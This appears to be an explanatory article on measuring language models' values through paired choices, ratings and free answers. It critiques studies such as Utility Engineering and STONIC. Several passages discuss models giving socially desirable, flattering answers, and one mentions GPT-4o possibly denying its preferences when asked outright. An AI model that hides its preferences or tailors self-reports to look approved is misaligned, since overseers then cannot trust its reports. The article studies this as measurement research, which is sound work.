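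The same pairs and instructions would work for models answering as themselves, but there would be no assigned profile to compare the scores with. Researchers would have to compare them with behaviour instead, for example by checking whether models that choose the statements about diligence also finish more of their tasks. That comparison needs many models, or many versions of one model trained to differ in known ways.

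## Applying paired choices to values

A trait describes how someone usually behaves, while a value is something they consider important, such as honesty, security or tradition. A person can value order and still have a messy desk. Values matter most when they conflict, as when someone who cares about both honesty and kindness has to decide whether to tell a hurtful truth. In a paired choice, the respondent states directly which of two values comes first.

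Many studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Few people object to most of these, though power is an exception. Most value statements are therefore near the top of the desirability scale, which makes it easy to find pairs with similar ratings. But the scale may not show which of two admirable things people admire more, as with the personality statements that both scored 9.00.

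### What a choice between two goods shows

Suppose a questionnaire pairs "It is important to tell people the truth" with "It is important to spare people's feelings", and raters find the two equally desirable. If a model picks the statement about truth almost every time, whichever statement comes first, it puts candour ahead of kindness when it has to choose between these two statements.

The choice doesn't show that the model cares much about candour, or that it doesn't care about kindness. Imagine three models for which the importance of each value, from 0 to 10, is known:

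| Model | Candour | Kindness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | Candour |
| B | 2 | 1 | Candour |
| C | 8 | 9 | Kindness |

Models A and B make the same choice, although B holds both values only weakly. Model C makes the opposite choice, but its values are nearly the same as A's. A researcher who treated the choice as a test of honesty would pass B and fail C.

To test whether a model holds a value such as candour at all, researchers could pair it with something minor, such as keeping replies short. If the model chooses brevity, it probably doesn't value candour much. Choosing candour is harder to interpret, because that answer also makes the model look better.

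The choice also doesn't show whether the model would keep the same priority in other situations. It might put candour first when a patient asks about a test result and kindness first when a child shows it a drawing. Varying the stakes would show where its preference changes. In a real conversation, the model might not have to choose, because it could tell the truth gently.

### Fitting a scale to many choices

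*Utility Engineering* used paired choices to place 500 outcomes on a single preference scale for each of 23 models. The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty, Japanese citizenship for some AIs, and receiving a kayak. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter.

In *Utility Engineering*, each language model saw a pair of outcomes ten times in each order, and the researchers pooled the 20 answers. If a language model chose an outcome nine times when it came first and seven times when it came second, its preference for that outcome was 80%. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model that has an average utility μ and a variance for each outcome, but no traits or loadings. This model describes one language model at a time, so it doesn't need the large sample of respondents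 that the personality version does.

The researchers' program selected about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, mostly pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few earlier comparisons. To test the fit, the researchers checked whether the utilities predicted the model's preferences in other, randomly drawn pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% for simulated random answers. Accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

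The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or relabelled the options. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. The preferences are therefore far from random, and they partly match the models' open-ended answers.

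Paired choices still show only how a model ranks values, not whether it holds them. Adding the same amount to every μ changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero to separate what the model values from what it doesn't. Absolute rules also fit the scale badly because, as the researchers acknowledge, a rule such as never lying would require infinite utilities.

### Consistent choices can still be flattering

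Researchers who use paired choices to study AI values usually don't match the options for desirability. In *Utility Engineering*, the program chose pairs based on the model's estimated utilities and how often the outcomes had already been compared. The random pairs used for testing could pair a kayak with an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The model's choice between such unequal outcomes is easy to predict, so these pairs raise the prediction accuracy without revealing much about the model.

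A model that always gave the approved answer would do very well on these tests, as it would on Li and colleagues' consistency indices. The researchers found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested overlapping training data as the reason. Utilities would also converge if the models had learned the same idea of the approved answer.

A later application of the method shows how much more coherent a model's preferences can look when pairs are unmatched. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) studied GPT-5.1 using 48 educational principles developed with experts. Each principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times each. Its preferences were free of cycles in 99.78% of the sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its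 preferences.

Autenrieth argues that the three variants prevent socially desirable responding. But about two thirds of the pairs compare different variants, such as a scenario that follows one principle and one that contradicts another, and many of these pairs have an obvious best answer.

Suppose a model always preferred scenarios that follow a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle, but flipped a coin between scenarios of the same variant. A cycle could then occur only if all three scenarios were of the same variant. The chance of that is

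(47/143) × (46/142) ≈ 0.106

and a quarter of those triples would be cycles. The model would therefore be free of cycles in about 97.3% of triples without having any view on which principles matter more. GPT-5.1 did better than this, so it probably does rank the principles to some extent, but 99.78% is much less impressive against 97.3% than against the 75% expected from pure coin flips.

Okada and colleagues' procedure for rating and pairing personality statements could also produce matched pairs of value statements. Researchers could collect desirability ratings for the existing 500 outcomes and recalculate how accurately the utilities predict choices, using only pairs with similar ratings. If accuracy stayed high, general approval could not be the main explanation.

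### Allowing the answer "no preference"

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

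Because of the logarithm, a modest preference can produce a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same slope a, and their intercepts b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). For example, a hypothetical slope of 0.2 and difference of 0.46 give a rate of about 10 to 1. That difference is modest on a scale where utilities run from roughly −3 to 3.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the preferences came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They had it compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions, on two graded scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale offered that option in the middle.

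This is strong evidence against treating the exchange rates as settled values, but it covers only one model and one kind of question. Khan and colleagues did not retest the 500 outcomes, the low rate of cycles or the accuracy of the fitted utilities. They also averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the unequal treatment of countries but not the exchange rates.

The neutral answer also doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. "No preference" is the most socially desirable answer to this question, and a biased model could choose it for that reason. *Utility Engineering* notes that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. The disagreement is about whether a forced choice reveals a bias that would otherwise stay hidden, or creates one by making the model break a tie.

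Researchers could help settle this by offering GPT-4o a choice between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, with "No preference" as a third option. A model that values lives equally should save the ten. If GPT-4o chose the one, the lack of a midpoint could not explain it. If it still answered "No preference", it would probably be avoiding the comparison, because valuing each life equally would not make the two options equal.

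### The same situations in three formats

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared ratings, choices and free answers on the same material. They used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, covering everyday problems, moral choices and dilemmas about AI. Each situation came with two possible responses, except for 104 that came with five.

They tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty used instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, and 15 used base models, which lack that training. All the models were open-weight, so the results may not hold for the leading proprietary ones.

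Each configuration answered in three ways:

- It rated each response separately on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- It chose between two responses, in both orders.
- It wrote its own answer without seeing the responses.

In another test, the model chose between its own answer and each of the supplied responses. The temperature was zero and each prompt ran once.

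To count a result as supported, Chetvergov and colleagues required at least 80% valid answers in each of the four collections, a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and a consistent direction across collections. Many base models failed to give answers in the required form. These are the main results:

| Finding | Configurations with an estimate | Met every criterion | Median result |
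|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings predict choices | 17 | 10 | Agreement of 73% |
| Own answer preferred | 24 | 17 | +0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Order affects choices | 23 | 18 | 2 percentage points towards A |
| Similar values in ratings and choices | 17 | 0 | Correlation of 0.73 |
| Similar values in ratings and free answers | 18 | 0 | Correlation of 0.43 |
| Similar values in choices and free answers | 23 | 0 | Correlation of 0.50 |

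To measure whether ratings matched choices, each pair scored 1 if the configuration chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. All 17 configurations with an estimate scored above chance in every collection. The other seven each failed at least one criterion and had no estimate, so they are not evidence that ratings and choices disagree.

Ties may make the link between ratings and choices look weaker than it is. If 40% of the pairs were tied, an overall agreement of 73% would mean the model chose the higher-rated response in 88% of the remaining pairs. Ties are likely when both responses are good, which is also when a forced choice adds the most to a rating.

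The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations that met the criteria, with ten leaning towards A and eight towards B. The median is small because these opposite leans cancel out, but some individual effects are much larger. Ministral 8B chose A 65.7% of the time. A model that sticks with the same option when the order is swapped answers A once and B once, so Ministral 8B must have given the same letter in both orders on at least 31% of the pairs.

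### Why the value profiles differ

To compare values across formats, Chetvergov and colleagues used a language model to label which of Schwartz's ten values each response supported or opposed. They then combined these labels into a profile for each format. The average profiles ranked the values differently, as these six show:

| Value | Rank in ratings | Rank in choices | Rank in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
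| Conformity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Achievement | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Power | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Some of the differences come from the sample, since the free-answer column includes many base models whose ratings and choices were unusable. The correlations in the earlier table avoid this problem by comparing formats within each configuration.

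Those correlations suggest that ratings and choices are closer to each other than either is to free answers, but this may be because the profiles for ratings and choices come from the same supplied responses with the same labels. If the labelling model wrongly marks a response as supporting security, the error enters both profiles and makes them more alike. Free answers are new texts, so the labelling model makes different errors on them.

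Labelling free answers was also difficult. The main labelling method identified no value in 47% of them, which is why no configuration met the criteria for comparing profiles. Three people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation of 0.50 between choices and free answers is therefore exploratory, and noisy labels may have lowered it.

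The formats can also differ for a good reason. In a case involving divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. In its own answer, the model recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. An adviser could sensibly approve of all three responses, so they don't contradict one another, but each would give a different impression of the model's values.

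Free answers may also differ because they let a model avoid the conflict. A model asked whether to be candid or kind can write a reply that is both. This might help explain why all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answers to the supplied responses. They may also have recognised their own style, although Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own writing in other material. In either case, the preference doesn't show that the model holds a particular value.

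Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the three profiles separately instead of averaging them. Averaging would be reasonable if the formats were noisy measures of the same thing, but the results don't establish that they are.

### What agreement between formats can prove

A study of emotional labour, or managing the feelings one shows to others, found closer agreement between formats. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) wrote 500 everyday scenarios, each with three possible reactions: surface acting (faking a feeling), deep acting (changing how one actually feels, for example by seeing the situation differently) and genuine expression (showing what one feels).

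GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. It chose one reaction to each scenario and, in a separate run, rated how likely it was to choose each reaction from 1 to 5. The table shows how the characters' traits correlated with the share of choices and with the average rating:

| Trait | Reaction | Choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Surface acting | −0.45 | −0.28 |
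| Conscientiousness | Deep acting | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | Genuine expression | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Emotional stability | Surface acting | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Emotional stability | Deep acting | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Emotional stability | Genuine expression | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Agreeableness | Surface acting | −0.28 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | Deep acting | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | Genuine expression | −0.07 | 0.19 |

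The results for conscientiousness and emotional stability are similar in both formats, so the negative correlations are not just a result of the fixed total in the choices. Ratings have no fixed total, and conscientious characters still rated genuine expression lower.

For agreeableness, all three correlations are positive in the ratings, as they would be if agreeable characters rated everything higher. None is statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

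Agreement between formats doesn't rule out a skew that affects both. Without a persona, GPT-5.4 chose deep acting in 68% of a subset of 50 scenarios and surface acting in 10%. Saim and Jiang suspect that models avoid surface acting because it seems socially undesirable. The reactions were not matched for desirability, and the writing instructions required each example of surface acting to include an involuntary sign of the hidden feeling, such as trembling hands. If every character avoids surface acting equally, that avoidance doesn't change the correlations with traits in either format.

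Ratings and choices can also agree on a result that differs from human behaviour, so switching from one to the other would not reveal the difference. Saim and Jiang note that earlier studies of people linked conscientiousness with more genuine expression, whereas GPT-5.4's characters showed the opposite in both formats.

A simple calculation shows the general problem. Suppose the answers about a set of statements depend on the model's real priorities, on general approval of each statement and on random error. If these are independent, and both formats contain them in the same proportions, the correlation between the formats is

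(variance from priorities + variance from approval) / total variance

If error accounts for 20% of the variance, the correlation is 0.80 whether priorities account for 60% and approval for 20%, or the reverse. High agreement is therefore equally compatible with mostly accurate answers and mostly flattering ones.

Agreement between formats is still useful for ruling out causes that affect only one of them. If a preference appears in both separate ratings and counterbalanced choices, neither a lean towards the high end of the rating scale nor a habit of choosing a particular position can explain it. Disagreement shows that the format affects the answer, as Khan and colleagues found when five models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. On three of six cultural dimensions, comparing the letters directly gave significantly different results from rating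 them separately. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first had larger effects on most dimensions, so other parts of the format mattered too.

Matching responses on desirability would make agreement between a model's ratings and its choices more informative. Raters could judge the desirability of the responses that Chetvergov and colleagues used, and researchers could then check whether the model's ratings still predict its choices between equally desirable responses. If they don't, general desirability probably explained most of the agreement. If they do, the model has a consistent priority that general desirability can't explain, provided that the raters' idea of a desirable response is close to the model's own. Another self-report format can't show whether the model acts on that priority.
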